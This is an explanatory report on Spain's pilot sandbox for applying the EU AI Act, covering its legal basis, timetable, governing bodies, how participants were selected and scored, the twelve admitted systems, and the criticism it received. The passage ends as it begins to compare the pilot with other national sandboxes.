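# Spain's pilot regulatory sandbox for the EU AI Act

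## Origins, timetable and the bodies in charge

Spain's pilot regulatory sandbox was a public programme in which companies applied the requirements of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, to their own AI systems. Officials and outside experts advised the companies and checked the results. The Spanish government and the European Commission presented the programme in Brussels in June 2022, when the law was still a proposal. Twelve systems entered it in 2025, and it closed on 12 June 2026. *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, 2026) reports that eleven systems received diplomas at the closing ceremony for completing the programme. The main product, a set of sixteen guides to complying with the Act, came out six months before the programme closed.

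### The AI Act and the idea of a sandbox

The Commission proposed the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in April 2021, and the EU's legislators adopted it in June 2024. The documentation service of Spain's lower house, the Congreso de los Diputados (2026), distinguishes four groups under the Act in its dossier *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza*: banned practices, high-risk systems, systems with specific transparency duties, and applications of limited or minimal risk. The pilot was about the high-risk group.

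An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside check under EU law before it can be sold. Or it may serve one of the uses listed in an annex to the Act, which include selecting job applicants, scoring people's credit, deciding admission to schools and universities, identifying people at a distance by their biometric traits, running critical infrastructure, and various tasks of police, border authorities and courts.

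Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and markets it under its own name. The provider needs a process for managing risks, data of sufficient quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, clear instructions for use and a way for people to oversee the system while it runs. The system must also be adequately accurate, robust and secure. Before marketing it, the provider (or, for some systems, an outside body) checks these requirements in a conformity assessment. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, also has duties. Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products on the market, can order corrections or impose penalties.

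Much of the difficulty lies in words like "adequately". A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants has to decide how accurate it must be, and for which people to measure that accuracy, because the Act does not specify either. Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, are meant to help, since a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. But the standards were still unfinished when the pilot closed, and the ministry offered its guides as a practical reference to use until the standards are approved.

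In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests a product for a limited time under a public authority's guidance and supervision. The company learns what the authority expects, and the authority learns where its rules are unclear or hard to carry out. The AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox or share one with other states. Spain started its pilot under a national decree before that duty existed. Companies that completed the pilot did not receive a certificate valid under the Act.

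### The launch in Brussels

The launch took place on 27 June 2022 at the Commission's headquarters, under the title "Bringing the AI Regulation Forward". Thierry Breton, then European Commissioner for the Internal Market, and Nadia Calviño, then first vice-president of the Spanish government, opened the event remotely, according to CEN-CENELEC, the pair of European standards organisations. Cinzia Missiroli, CEN-CENELEC's director for standardisation and digital solutions, spoke about how experience from sandboxes could feed into European standards. She was on a panel about small firms with Dragoş Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament; Daniel Všetečka of the Czech industry ministry; and Sebastian Toffaletti of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance.

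Spain took on nearly all the work in the plan that the European Commission (2022) described in *First regulatory sandbox on Artificial Intelligence presented*. It would try out the requirements of the future law, including conformity assessment and the monitoring of systems after sale, document how participants met each obligation, and turn the lessons into guidelines that small companies could follow. It would also develop methods of control for the national authorities that would supervise the law. This last task is easy to overlook because later publicity was mostly about help for companies.

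The Commission committed to much less. It would pursue cooperation with other member states through an existing expert group on AI and the digitalisation of businesses, and the results "may be used" in preparing the law's implementation. It did not commit to adopting the Spanish guides. The Spanish government later described the sandbox as developed "in collaboration with" the Commission, but the two sides had announced only this limited form of collaboration.

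Spain controlled the pilot's budget of about €4.3 million for approximately three years, which came from the Recovery and Resilience funds that the EU had assigned to the country. Within Spain's recovery plan, the budget was part of the national AI strategy. The decree that later governed the pilot ruled out any compensation to participants, in cash or in kind, and the independent experts who advised them also worked unpaid.

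The organisers also invited other member states to follow or join the pilot, hoping it might grow into a pan-European sandbox. Four years later the ministry still described the programme as open to them, but in its account of the closing event it did not name any that had joined.

### Promised dates and actual dates

The pilot missed both dates that the Commission gave at the launch. Tests were due to begin in October 2022, and results were due in the second half of 2023, while Spain held the presidency of the Council of the EU.

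| Step | Promised in June 2022 | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Draft decree | no date given | May 2023 |
| Pre-registration of interested companies and experts | no date given | October 2023 |
| Decree | no date given | November 2023 |
| Call for applications | no date given | December 2024 |
| Provisional selection, before which no tests could begin | tests from October 2022 | 3 April 2025 |
| Guides | results in the second half of 2023 | December 2025 |
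| Closing event | about three years of funding | 12 June 2026 |

Testing therefore began at least two and a half years late, and the guides appeared two years after the latest date the organisers had promised for results. If the three years of funding ran from the launch, the funding ended less than three months after the provisional selection.

The government gave no reason for the delay, either in the decree, in its announcement of the call or in its account of the closing event. No outside explanation seems to exist, but the documents allow some inferences.

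The October 2022 date was unrealistic given the legal route that Spain eventually took. The decree rests on Law 28/2022 of 21 December 2022, a law to promote start-ups whose Article 16 provides for controlled test environments. The government then took five more months to publish a draft decree. The Spanish law firm ECIJA (2023) published a *Nota informativa* on the draft on 30 May, and CECU (2023), a consumer federation, sent in comments the same month. Consultation took up the summer. The competition authority, the CNMC (2023), received the draft on 5 July and adopted its *Informe sobre el PRD que establece un entorno controlado de pruebas* on 25 July. Several ministries and the data protection agency also had to report. The cabinet approved the decree on 7 November. Spain had a caretaker government by then, which may in principle handle only ordinary business, and the preamble cites the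 rule that allows exceptions for urgency or the general interest.

Pre-registration, which let the government gauge interest, had opened by then. The trade outlet ESMARTCITY noted that it gave nobody an advantage in the later call.

The longest gap was the thirteen months between the decree taking effect and the call for applications. The government had brought the decree into force the day after its publication, citing the need to get the sandbox going quickly. During those thirteen months, a new ministry took over the department responsible, and the EU adopted the AI Act. The government may have been waiting for the final law, since the decree had used a negotiating draft of November 2022 as its reference text, but no official has given this as the reason. The call appeared on 20 December 2024, and the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2024) presented it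 as fulfilling a commitment the minister had made in an appearance that October. The plan was for a year's work in three phases: training and advice, then changes to the systems, then a compliance check.

The late start benefited participants by letting them work towards an adopted law, but the pilot lost its chance to influence the negotiations. Companies also received the results a year and a half after the Act was adopted, when they could have had them before.

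### SEDIA, AESIA and the Commission

SEDIA, the State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence in the digital ministry, was in charge of the sandbox. The decree, published in the official gazette (BOE) as *Real Decreto 817/2023* (2023), made it the "competent body" throughout. SEDIA issued the call for applications, one of its subdirectorates assessed them, and the Secretary of State who headed it chose the participants. SEDIA then reviewed each participant's self-assessment of compliance and could remove companies that fell short. It had to do all this with its existing resources.

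AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, supported SEDIA in evaluating the applications, took part in the programme as a market surveillance authority, and hosts the finished guides on its website. It did not run the pilot, and it does not appear in any of the decree's thirty articles, although the government had approved the agency's statute less than three months before the decree.

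The mistake is easy to make. AESIA's statute, the BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), lists the promotion of test environments first among the agency's tasks, and its preamble refers to future guides that AESIA would use to teach companies about the European requirements. AESIA now offers the guides for download, and it presented the plans for the next phase at the closing event.

The Secretary of State who leads SEDIA also chairs AESIA by right of office, and the statute attaches the agency to the ministry through SEDIA. AESIA has its own legal personality, its own director and a guarantee of autonomy in its work. But because its chair is the official whose department ran the pilot, a favourable assessment of the pilot from AESIA would carry less weight than one from an outside evaluator.

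The Commission had an advisory role after the launch. The decree allowed it to join the progress meetings that SEDIA was to call each month, but gave it no say over who entered or who passed. Its AI Office, which oversees the application of the AI Act together with the national authorities, advised during the pilot and sent representatives to the closing event. ESMARTCITY's 2023 description of a pilot led by Spain and supported by the Commission is about right.

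### What AESIA can do in late 2026

AESIA's statute covers supervision, inspection and penalties, as far as European AI law provides for them. It leaves existing powers over medicines and medical devices with the health ministry and the medicines agency, and those over working conditions with the labour ministry and its inspectorate. How far AESIA can already use its power to fine is less clear than news coverage suggests. El Plural (2026), a Spanish news site, reported in September that the agency had held full power since August 2025 to fine up to €35 million.

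The AI Act harmonises the maximum fines, but as the Congreso dossier explains, each member state must designate the competent authorities and set the procedure for imposing penalties. Spain plans to do this through an organic law on the good use and governance of AI, which has moved slowly. The cabinet approved a first draft in March 2025 (ESMARTCITY, 2025), only weeks before SEDIA chose the pilot's participants, and sent a bill to parliament on 26 May 2026. According to the parliamentary gazette, the Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales (2026), members had until 30 June to propose amendments to the *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza*. In August the bill was still in committee.

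The bill would make AESIA the central supervisor, according to the government's summary in La Moncloa's *Council of Ministers* (2026), but other authorities would share the supervision. Linklaters' *Spain approves draft AI governance law* explains that AI systems outside product legislation, such as those for employment, education and biometrics, would largely fall to AESIA, the data protection authority or the governing council of the judiciary, depending on the sector. AESIA would be the single point of contact and, according to DLA Piper's *Spain government approves the draft organic law on the proper use* (2026), would also operate the national sandbox that the AI Act requires. In *The Government approves the draft Organic Act on the responsible use*, ECIJA interprets the bill as giving the power to impose penalties to the market surveillance authorities as a group. Until parliament passes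 the bill, AESIA has a general mandate to supervise and penalise, but no national rules settle which cases belong to it or how it may fine a company.

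## What the legal texts allowed and required

The decree let companies practise complying with the AI Act before it bound them. Existing law still applied to them in full, and passing SEDIA's check gave them no legal advantage afterwards. The sandboxes that the AI Act requires member states to set up offer participants more, including protection from some fines.

### The legal basis and the stand-in text

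Article 16 of Law 28/2022, on which the decree is based, allows test environments for assessing innovations in regulated activities or trying other ways of supervising those activities. The law requires an overriding reason of general interest, equal access and as little distortion of competition as possible.

When the government approved the decree, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, were still negotiating the AI Act. The decree therefore used the Council's position, a draft from November 2022, in place of the final law. Its annexes copied the Council's list of high-risk uses and referred participants to Articles 9 to 15 of the draft, which contain the technical requirements. SEDIA was to update its technical documents if the negotiations changed the proposal significantly.

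CECU argued that the Council's version of the AI Act protected fundamental rights less well than the amendments Parliament's committees had voted for in May 2023, and it asked Spain to test those too. The government kept the Council's version but opened the sandbox to general-purpose systems and to foundation models, which developers train on very large amounts of data and can adapt to many tasks.

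### Who could enter

Under Article 5, companies and public bodies could enter if they were resident in Spain or had a permanent establishment there. Others had to join a consortium with a Spanish lead member. A deployer could enter only with its provider. A provider could propose several systems if they belonged to different categories, but SEDIA would admit only one.

The system also had to be mature enough to reach the market during the sandbox or at its end. This made a full compliance check feasible within a year, but the pilot would provide little evidence about designing a product around the requirements from the start.

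The decree barred five kinds of system:

- systems for military, defence or national security purposes
- systems that use subliminal techniques likely to cause harm
- systems that exploit people's age, disability or social situation in harmful ways
- systems that score people on their behaviour or personality and lead to unjustified treatment
- real-time biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement, except to find victims, prevent serious threats or locate suspects of serious crimes

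### From the plan to the declaration of compliance

Article 11 sets out the requirements to be tested, which are essentially the provider's duties under the AI Act with small differences in wording. For example, the provider must disclose if people cannot oversee a system in real time.

Under the article's second paragraph, each participant agreed with SEDIA at the start on an implementation plan that determined which requirements the participant would address. Two companies could therefore complete the programme after doing different amounts of work, so the number of diplomas does not show how many systems met every requirement.

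Participants then adapted their systems with the help of draft guides and individual advice. They also had to report on how the changes affected the gender gap. Article 13 governs the check that followed:

1. The provider, with the deployer if there was one, assessed its own work. It checked the agreed requirements, its quality management, its technical documentation and its plan for monitoring the system after sale.
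2. It filed the documents with SEDIA, which examined them.
3. If SEDIA was satisfied, the provider presented its self-assessment in person and defended it.
4. If SEDIA was not satisfied, the provider had three months to correct the failures. SEDIA could also demand specific tests.
5. A provider that still fell short had to leave.

This review relied mainly on documents. SEDIA could order tests but was not required to, and the decree does not require anyone outside the company to run the system and measure its accuracy. A favourable result is therefore good evidence that a company could document its compliance and explain it to officials, but weaker evidence that the system worked as described.

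Article 14 added a monitoring system to follow the product in use, in proportion to its risks. For a product already on the market, the provider could limit the monitoring to one or a few customers. The decree set no minimum monitoring period.

Under Article 18, SEDIA had to keep business secrets, commercial plans and everything from the self-assessments confidential. It could use the information for guides only after anonymising it completely, and needed a participant's consent to present its practices as an example. At the end, each participant submitted a report and received proof of participation with an assessment of its results. Outsiders do not see these files and depend on the general report of conclusions that the decree requires SEDIA to publish.

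SEDIA could also end a company's participation early under Article 25. The grounds included breaking the rules, withholding information, committing too few resources, a serious incident or malfunction, and a risk not identified in the application. SEDIA had to hear the company first and give reasons, but owed it no compensation. A company that wanted to leave also had to give a reason, and could assume SEDIA consented if it did not reply within fifteen working days.

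### What participants did not get

A product that needed an outside assessment under sector law still needed it before going on sale. Participants had to comply with data protection law, and Article 17 made them liable for damage their system caused through a breach of the rules, negligence or intent. Other authorities kept all their powers.

Participants took on some extra legal risk because they had to tell SEDIA promptly of any serious incident that might be a breach of existing law. Where sector law covered the system, SEDIA would pass the report to the responsible authority, which could act on it as it saw fit. The decree gave companies no protection for reporting.

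### The comparison with the AI Act

Juli Ponce Solé, a jurist at the University of Barcelona, concludes in his survey of Spanish sandboxes, *Análisis jurídico de los entornos de pruebas regulatorios (sandboxes) existentes en España* (2026), that the pilot does not meet the requirements of Article 57 of the AI Act, which came after it. He expects sandboxes under that article to work in much the same way day to day, but the legal consequences for participants are different.

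| | Spanish decree | AI Act, Articles 57 to 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | No protection | No fines under the Act for participants who keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith |
| Damage to others | Participant liable for breach, negligence or intent | Participant liable under EU and national law |
| Final documents | Proof of participation and an assessment of results, with no effect outside the sandbox | Proof and an exit report, usable in conformity assessment |
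| Personal data | Ordinary data protection law | Reuse of existing data for some public-interest systems, under strict conditions |
| Effect abroad | None | The same legal effects across the EU |

The lack of protection from fines mattered less for Spanish participants under the AI Act than under other laws. The Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply while the pilot ran, so nobody could fine a company for breaching them. But the decree also lacked Article 57's protection from fines under other laws, such as data protection law, which applies when the authority responsible for the other law takes an active part in the supervision and gives guidance that the participant follows.

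Tucuvi Care's Health Manager, one of the twelve systems selected, illustrates the difference. This medical software monitors patients' condition through telephone calls conducted by a conversational assistant called LOLA. The company's file is confidential, but we can outline the system's path from the rules.

Under the decree, Tucuvi had to declare its compliance with data protection law, agree on a plan, adapt the software and defend its self-assessment. A version not yet on the market still had to pass the separate medical device assessment. The outside body responsible for that assessment could observe the self-assessment but did not have to take it into account. Tucuvi needed a legal basis under ordinary data protection law to train LOLA on calls that a hospital had recorded for patient care. The company was liable if its negligence caused LOLA to miss a warning sign and a patient came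 to harm as a result.

Tucuvi would leave a sandbox under the Act with an exit report that the outside body must take "positively into account" to speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent. The Act does not specify how much time this should save. Article 59 could let Tucuvi reuse the recordings, because public health is among the purposes it allows. But Tucuvi would have to show that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough, keep the recordings in an isolated environment, delete them afterwards and not use them to make decisions about the patients. Tucuvi would still have to compensate an injured patient.

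A credit-scoring system, such as the one Dedomena brought to the pilot, would gain less from Article 59, because scoring borrowers for a bank hardly fits the public interests it lists.

### The implementing act and the new deadlines

Much of this depends on an implementing act, the detailed rules that the Commission must adopt under Article 58. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*, which shows the old and amended texts side by side, these rules must make sandboxes free for small firms, apart from exceptional costs. They must also ensure that applicants receive a decision within three months and that every member state recognises participation in another's sandbox.

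The Commission published draft rules and took comments on them until 13 January 2026, according to its *Regulatory Sandboxes* notice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) commented in March. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) reports that the Commission had still not adopted the rules by 1 April, and warns that providers might seek out the least strict national sandbox.

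The Digital Omnibus then changed the rules and the timetable. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The regulation added sandbox governance, including the role of data protection authorities, to the subjects of the implementing act.

The Digital Omnibus on AI also gave member states another year, until 2 August 2027, to open their sandboxes and allowed the Commission's AI Office to run one at EU level, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

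The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six weeks after the pilot's closing event. It gave companies that had prepared for an August deadline sixteen more months. The delay reduced the immediate value of their early preparation but gave other companies more time to use the pilot's guides.

### What the three reviewing bodies asked for

The CNMC worried mainly about competition. Participants would have products better adapted to the law when it took effect, and they might learn things their rivals could not or steer the guides in their own favour. It therefore wanted clear entry rules, enough places for nearly all interested firms, and guides written only by public authorities.

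The government accepted several of the CNMC's specific requests. The final decree defines foundation models, which the draft had left undefined, and describes safety components more precisely. It no longer excludes systems built solely for scientific research, and it drops a preference for public bodies in selecting participants. But the government kept the residence rule, although the CNMC thought it poorly justified for a law that would apply across the EU. It also kept the limit of one system per provider, left the weighting of the selection criteria to the call for applications, and allowed third parties to write guides.

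The decree's preamble lists a report from the data protection agency, the AEPD, without giving its content. The draft that the CNMC described in July 2023 had five annexes, and the final decree has seven. The two new annexes are a declaration of compliance with data protection law and a list of documents that SEDIA may demand as evidence, with links to the AEPD's own guidance. The most likely explanation is that the AEPD asked for them, though this is not stated in the decree.

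CECU got less of what it wanted. It asked for an assessment of each system's impact on fundamental rights, but the decree requires only the report on the gender gap. It also wanted either strict liability or a rule that participants must prove they were not at fault, since an injured person can rarely look inside an AI system. Article 17 kept ordinary fault-based liability. The government did not guarantee consumer groups or affected people a role, although it did let the independent experts contribute to the guides. CECU's clearest success was that the final list of high-risk uses covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, which CECU had found missing.

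CECU's most serious objection was that Spain might test systems that the EU was about to ban. The decree's list of eligible uses still included police tools for predicting who will commit a crime, and the final Act bans such predictions when they rest solely on profiling or personality traits. SEDIA selected no system of this kind, but it did select a facial-recognition product by Herta Security for surveillance in crowds, so CECU's broader concern about biometric surveillance applied to at least one selected system.

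### Is it a sandbox without legal relief?

The pilot was arguably not a sandbox. In the best-known model, an authority relaxes some rules so that a company can try something the law would otherwise forbid or make very difficult. Ponce Solé cites the Commission's 2023 guidance on lawmaking, according to which sandboxes usually include a temporary loosening of the rules, and he finds that most Spanish sandboxes allow for it. Companies that entered the pilot instead accepted more requirements than the law imposed on them, which is why the CNMC called it *sui generis*.

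Spain arguably had few rules it could relax, because the AI Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply and a Spanish decree cannot suspend EU law on data protection or medical devices. The Act's definition of a sandbox requires a controlled framework, a plan, a time limit and supervision by an authority, but does not mention exemptions. Ponce Solé accepts that a sandbox may consist of tailored guidance on how to comply.

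This reply seems right about the word, and SEDIA's powers to demand information, order tests and expel participants set the pilot apart from ordinary consultancy. But because the pilot offers no relief from rules or fines, it cannot show whether lifting them would lead companies to try things they otherwise would not, though it can provide evidence on whether guidance helps them comply.

Ponce Solé also raises the risk of capture, in which an authority that works closely with companies becomes too lenient towards them, though he says a focus on small firms may reduce it. SEDIA faced this risk because it both advised the participants and decided whether they had passed, and it had a political interest in a successful programme. He also cites work by the jurist Beatriz Belando Garín on the overlap with Spain's financial sandbox, which has different supervisors. A company with an AI product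 for banks may have to deal with both sandboxes.

### When the decree expired

The decree took effect on 10 November 2023 for at most 36 months, or until the AI Act became applicable in Spain, if that came first. Under the draft that the CNMC reviewed, the decree would have lapsed when the Act entered into force. That happened on 1 August 2024, more than four months before the call for applications. The CNMC had warned that tests might stop abruptly and asked for a way to continue them. The government did not add one, but it changed "entry into force" to "applicable", which kept the decree from lapsing before the call.

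Ponce Solé reasonably calls the final wording somewhat confusing, since the Act applies in stages. Its bans took effect in February 2025, before SEDIA had selected anyone, and the government evidently did not think they ended the decree. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. If the relevant date is instead when the high-risk duties apply, the Omnibus moved it beyond the 36-month limit, so the decree would expire at that limit.

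The decree therefore expired on 2 August 2026 or, at the latest, on 10 November 2026. It contains no clause allowing an extension, but the pilot had closed before either date. The decree allowed SEDIA to issue further calls, but a new round now needs another legal basis, which Article 11 of Spain's 2026 AI bill would help to provide.

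## How systems were selected and tested, and how other countries' sandboxes compare

The decree allowed general-purpose systems and foundation models to enter the pilot, but SEDIA's call for applications was limited to high-risk systems and offered at most twelve places.

### The call and the scoring

SEDIA explained the rules on 9 January 2025 in a presentation for applicants, *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas para una inteligencia artificial* (2025). A system qualified if it served one of the sensitive uses listed in the AI Act, or if it fell under EU law on machinery, medical devices or in vitro diagnostic devices (which test samples such as blood). This left out other regulated products that the Act covers, such as toys and lifts.

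A system not yet on the market had to have reached level 6 of 9 on the technology readiness scale, which roughly means that its developers had shown a prototype working in realistic conditions. Each application also had to include one to five small firms or start-ups, so a large company could enter only with a smaller one.

SEDIA scored the applications out of 100:

| Criterion | Maximum | Minimum to pass |
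|---|---|---|
| Innovation or technological complexity | 20 | 10 |
| Social, business or public-interest impact | 30 | 15 |
| Explainability and transparency of the algorithm | 5 | none |
| Alignment with the government's Charter of Digital Rights | 5 | none |
| Maturity of the system | 5 | none |
| Quality of the technical report | 10 | none |
| Type of entity (small firms, start-ups, users and collaborators) | 25 | none |
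| Total | 100 | 50 |

An application could fail for missing a minimum score even if its total was very good. For example, one with 9 points for innovation and full marks for everything else would have failed with 89 points.

The table also allowed an application to pass with no points for explainability, digital rights, maturity or its technical report, because ten points for innovation, 15 for impact and all 25 for the type of entity add up to the 50 needed. Five points for explainability seems low for a programme about trustworthy AI, especially when an application could earn five times as many for the make-up of the applying group. The weighting makes more sense if the main aim was to help small firms.

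Passing did not guarantee a place, because SEDIA took the two best systems in each sector. A company in a sector with few good applications could therefore get in with a lower score than a company rejected in a more competitive sector.

### Who applied and who got in

SEDIA planned to take applications from 23 December 2024 to 23 January 2025, but the window closed on 30 January. SEDIA received 44 applications and, on 6 March, sent 41 on for assessment (SEDIA, 2025). Two of the other three were duplicates, and the third came from the National Institute of Public Administration, which was not the provider of the system it submitted.

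One version of the ministry's closing release, *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026), attributes the 44 applications to 18 small and medium-sized firms, six start-ups and a French company. This cannot be right, since SEDIA's lists contain 41 different applicants. In April 2025 the ministry gave nearly the same figures for the organisations due to attend the first meeting, so the release's figures probably describe the firms behind the twelve admitted systems.

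SEDIA announced its provisional list of selected systems on 3 April. Two rejected applicants, Ubikare Zainketak and Findspo, objected without success, and SEDIA confirmed the list on 24 April in its final decision, the *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025). The decision gives a reason for every rejection and a score for every system that reached the scoring stage, which makes selection the best-documented part of the pilot.

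| Sector | Applications assessed | Systems admitted, with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, including in vitro diagnostics | 14 | Tucuvi Health Manager (69.60), Bit&Brain's CL@UDIA (68.20), Made of Genes' MoGIA-MetCare (60.45) |
| Critical infrastructure | 6 | Imotion's GuardianMobility AI (81.50), Loradix's cybersecurity system (71.08) |
| Access to services and benefits | 5 | Dedomena's credit scoring (77.00), a Galician research foundation's emergency-call system (65.45) |
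| Biometrics | 4 | Veridas Age Verification (78.85), Herta's BioSurveillance (72.13) |
| Employment | 4 | Adevinta's candidate ranking for InfoJobs (77.08), Shakers AI Matchmaker (53.98) |
| Machinery | 3 | Airbus's assistant for operators (63.33) |
| Education and training | 2 | none |
| Migration and asylum | 2 | none |
| Law, justice and democratic processes | 1 | none |

Under the sector rule, an applicant could win a place with a lower score than a rejected applicant from another sector. Shakers, which matches freelancers with business projects, took the second employment place with 53.98 points. Galicia's public health service scored 67.465 for a generative AI system that searches patients' records, but SEDIA rejected it because it came third among the medical applications, less than a point behind Bit&Brain. To make the group more varied, SEDIA then gave the last of the twelve places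 to Made of Genes, the best in vitro diagnostics applicant, although Galicia's health service had seven more points.

But the rule changed only one of the twelve places. If SEDIA had taken the twelve highest-scoring providers that met the minimums, it would have chosen Galicia's health service instead of Shakers. That seems a reasonable trade, because it gave the pilot a second system from employment, a sector where the Act's requirements are new to most companies.

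The 29 rejections fall into four groups:

- Eleven systems missed at least one minimum score. One of them, Horus ML's AItheroscope, had a total of 59.715, above Shakers, but too few points for innovation.
- Nine applicants did not show that their system was high-risk as the decree defined it.
- Eight systems passed but were not among the best two in their sector.
- Herta's second system, BioObserver, also passed, but a provider could enter only one.

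The sandbox was reserved for high-risk systems, and the nine applicants in the second group did not convince SEDIA that their systems qualified, even though they had prepared a technical report. CECU had warned in 2023 that classification would be uncertain, because the draft decree counted a listed use as high-risk only if the system's output mattered to the decision and could therefore cause a significant risk. A company has to settle this question before any of the Act's high-risk duties concern it, and these applications suggest that many find it hard, although some applicants may have hoped for free advice.

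The competition authority had asked for enough places for nearly all interested firms. In the event, eight qualified applicants went without one.

The pilot had no system from education, migration or justice because the few applications were weak. One education system and one asylum system met none of the minimums, and the asylum system was also too immature. The other three applicants had not shown that their systems were high-risk. SEDIA was probably right not to lower its standards to fill the gap, but the pilot produced no direct experience of systems that help decide on a school place, an asylum claim or a court case, where a mistake can be very hard for the person affected to undo.

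### What the twelve systems do

The ministry described each system in its April 2025 announcement, *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025).

Adevinta's system ranks applicants on the job site InfoJobs by how well their CVs fit a vacancy's requirements. A recruiter with several hundred applications may never open those near the bottom. This makes the Act's human oversight requirement difficult to meet in a meaningful way, even if a person makes every final decision.

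Herta's BioSurveillance recognises faces in video and can identify several people at once in crowded, fast-changing places. CECU had pointed out that the decree's limits on real-time identification by the police left room for private operators and for identification from recordings. The ministry did not disclose who would use BioSurveillance during the pilot or where.

Airbus brought a web application that lets its operators select a document of standard operating instructions and ask questions about it. The application answers from that document using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, so a general-purpose model did enter the pilot as a component of another company's product. This arrangement is common but awkward for compliance, since Airbus would be responsible for the accuracy of a system whose central part Google trained. Why a tool for answering questions about documents counts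 as high-risk machinery is also unclear from the description, but SEDIA accepted that it did, while rejecting the other two machinery applicants on this point.

Veridas checks the age of customers at vending machines that sell tobacco. Among the other biometric and service systems, Dedomena uses bank transactions to estimate whether people will repay a loan, and the Galician foundation's system processes transcripts of calls to the 112 emergency line. The remaining medical systems are CL@UDIA, which deals with sleep problems and collects data from devices worn at home, and MoGIA-MetCare, which deals with the risk of diseases such as diabetes. In critical infrastructure, GuardianMobility AI monitors transport networks for incidents, and Loradix protects data traffic in the remote management of electricity distribution.

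### Training, adaptation and the compliance check

SEDIA's presentation described a programme of 12 to 13 months. The companies would first take a course on each guide, with master classes by the outside experts. SEDIA would then help identify where each system fell short, and the company would commit to an adaptation plan with measures, staff and a schedule. Developers would make the changes in short cycles and test them with the system's users.

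For the compliance check that came next, SEDIA planned a simulated conformity assessment in addition to the self-assessment and the document review. AESIA or other bodies would examine the provider as they might under the Act. In the last phase, the companies would write and carry out a plan for monitoring the system after its release.

The simulation would have been the most informative part because it comes closest to what providers will face, but it is unclear whether it took place. The ministry's closing account has only three phases, and one Spanish version describes the third as "verification" of compliance with the Act, while the other describes it as "support" for compliance. Neither mentions a simulated assessment or the monitoring phase. The difference in wording may be a press officer's choice, but receiving support does not necessarily mean that a company passed a test.

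The programme ran for about fourteen months, from April 2025 to June 2026. It cost €4.3 million, or roughly €360,000 for each admitted system, though that sum also covered the guides.

Several authorities took part alongside SEDIA. *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (2025), the ministry's announcement of the guides, lists AESIA, the data protection agency, the Bank of Spain and the aviation safety agency. The Bank of Spain presumably dealt with Dedomena's credit scoring, and the aviation safety agency with Airbus's assistant. The ministry gave these authorities as examples, so others may have taken part. It did not mention the medicines agency or the labour inspectorate, although five of the twelve systems were medical or concerned employment.

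The unpaid expert group answered technical questions while the companies adapted their systems. Its members were independent professionals from universities, professional bodies, associations and business. They too received diplomas at the closing event, but the ministry did not name them in its announcements.

Eleven of the twelve systems finished. The ministry has not disclosed which one did not, or why. In December 2025 it still listed all twelve companies as participants, which suggests that the twelfth left late or failed the final check, unless the ministry reused its old list. If the company was expelled for inadequate compliance, that would be some evidence that SEDIA's check was more than a formality. A withdrawal might not be, since the company may have left because its product plans changed.

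No participant seems to have published a detailed account of what it changed or how much work that took, and the ministry's announcements quote the minister and the Secretary of State but no company. The Secretary of State praised the participants for turning the project into practical experience. She may well be right, but she was not an independent observer, since she headed the department that ran the programme.

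### Criticism of who took part

Civil-society groups asked for a place in AESIA well before the pilot began, in a joint statement of September 2022 published by Fair Trials, *Organizaciones de la sociedad civil reclamamos nuestra participación en la Agencia Estatal* (2022). They noted that Spain had offered itself as the test country for the new law, and argued that society should take part in the response because algorithms are technically complex and affect society widely.

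CECU made the point in more detail in its comments on the draft decree. The draft reserved the pilot's monitoring commission for public administrations, international bodies and authorities from other member states. Its expert group had no members representing consumers or vulnerable groups. CECU also wanted a public information period before SEDIA decided on applications, and it thought a single public statement at the end was not enough for outside scrutiny.

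The programme's design supports much of this criticism. The planned trials involved the provider, its collaborators and the "user", which in the decree means the organisation that deploys the system, such as a recruiter in the case of InfoJobs. The job seekers whom the software ranks had no assigned role in the trials, and applicants to the sandbox earned no points for involving them.

Confidentiality explains why the files are closed, but it is a weaker reason for keeping consumer representatives out of the monitoring commission. Companies might have refused to open their files in front of outsiders, but SEDIA could have bound the representatives to secrecy, and they would not have needed to see any code. Even if the pilot was about the provider's duties, a group representing job seekers could have told Adevinta which errors harm people most, such as ranking a parent lower because of a career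 break.

Spain's AI bill partly addresses the criticism. According to the ministry, the bill would require every future sandbox to include the authorities responsible for fundamental rights and those responsible for policy in the relevant sector. These are still public bodies, and the ministry does not mention including consumer groups.

Derechos Digitales' *Sandboxes para la IA en países de América Latina y Europa* (2025), a comparison by a Latin American digital-rights organisation, cites the scholar M. Nikolova's warning that consumers may mistake a regulator's supervision for an endorsement. The pilot encourages this mistake, because the ministry published the names of all twelve participants and handed out diplomas but did not publish its findings on any system or a list of the eleven that finished.

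### Sandboxes in Norway, France and the United Kingdom

Derechos Digitales compared Spain's plans with three other national sandboxes as they stood in May 2024, before any Spanish company had entered. Data protection authorities run the Norwegian and French sandboxes, which test AI projects against data protection law. The British one is an advice service run jointly by the regulators for communications, competition, data protection and finance.

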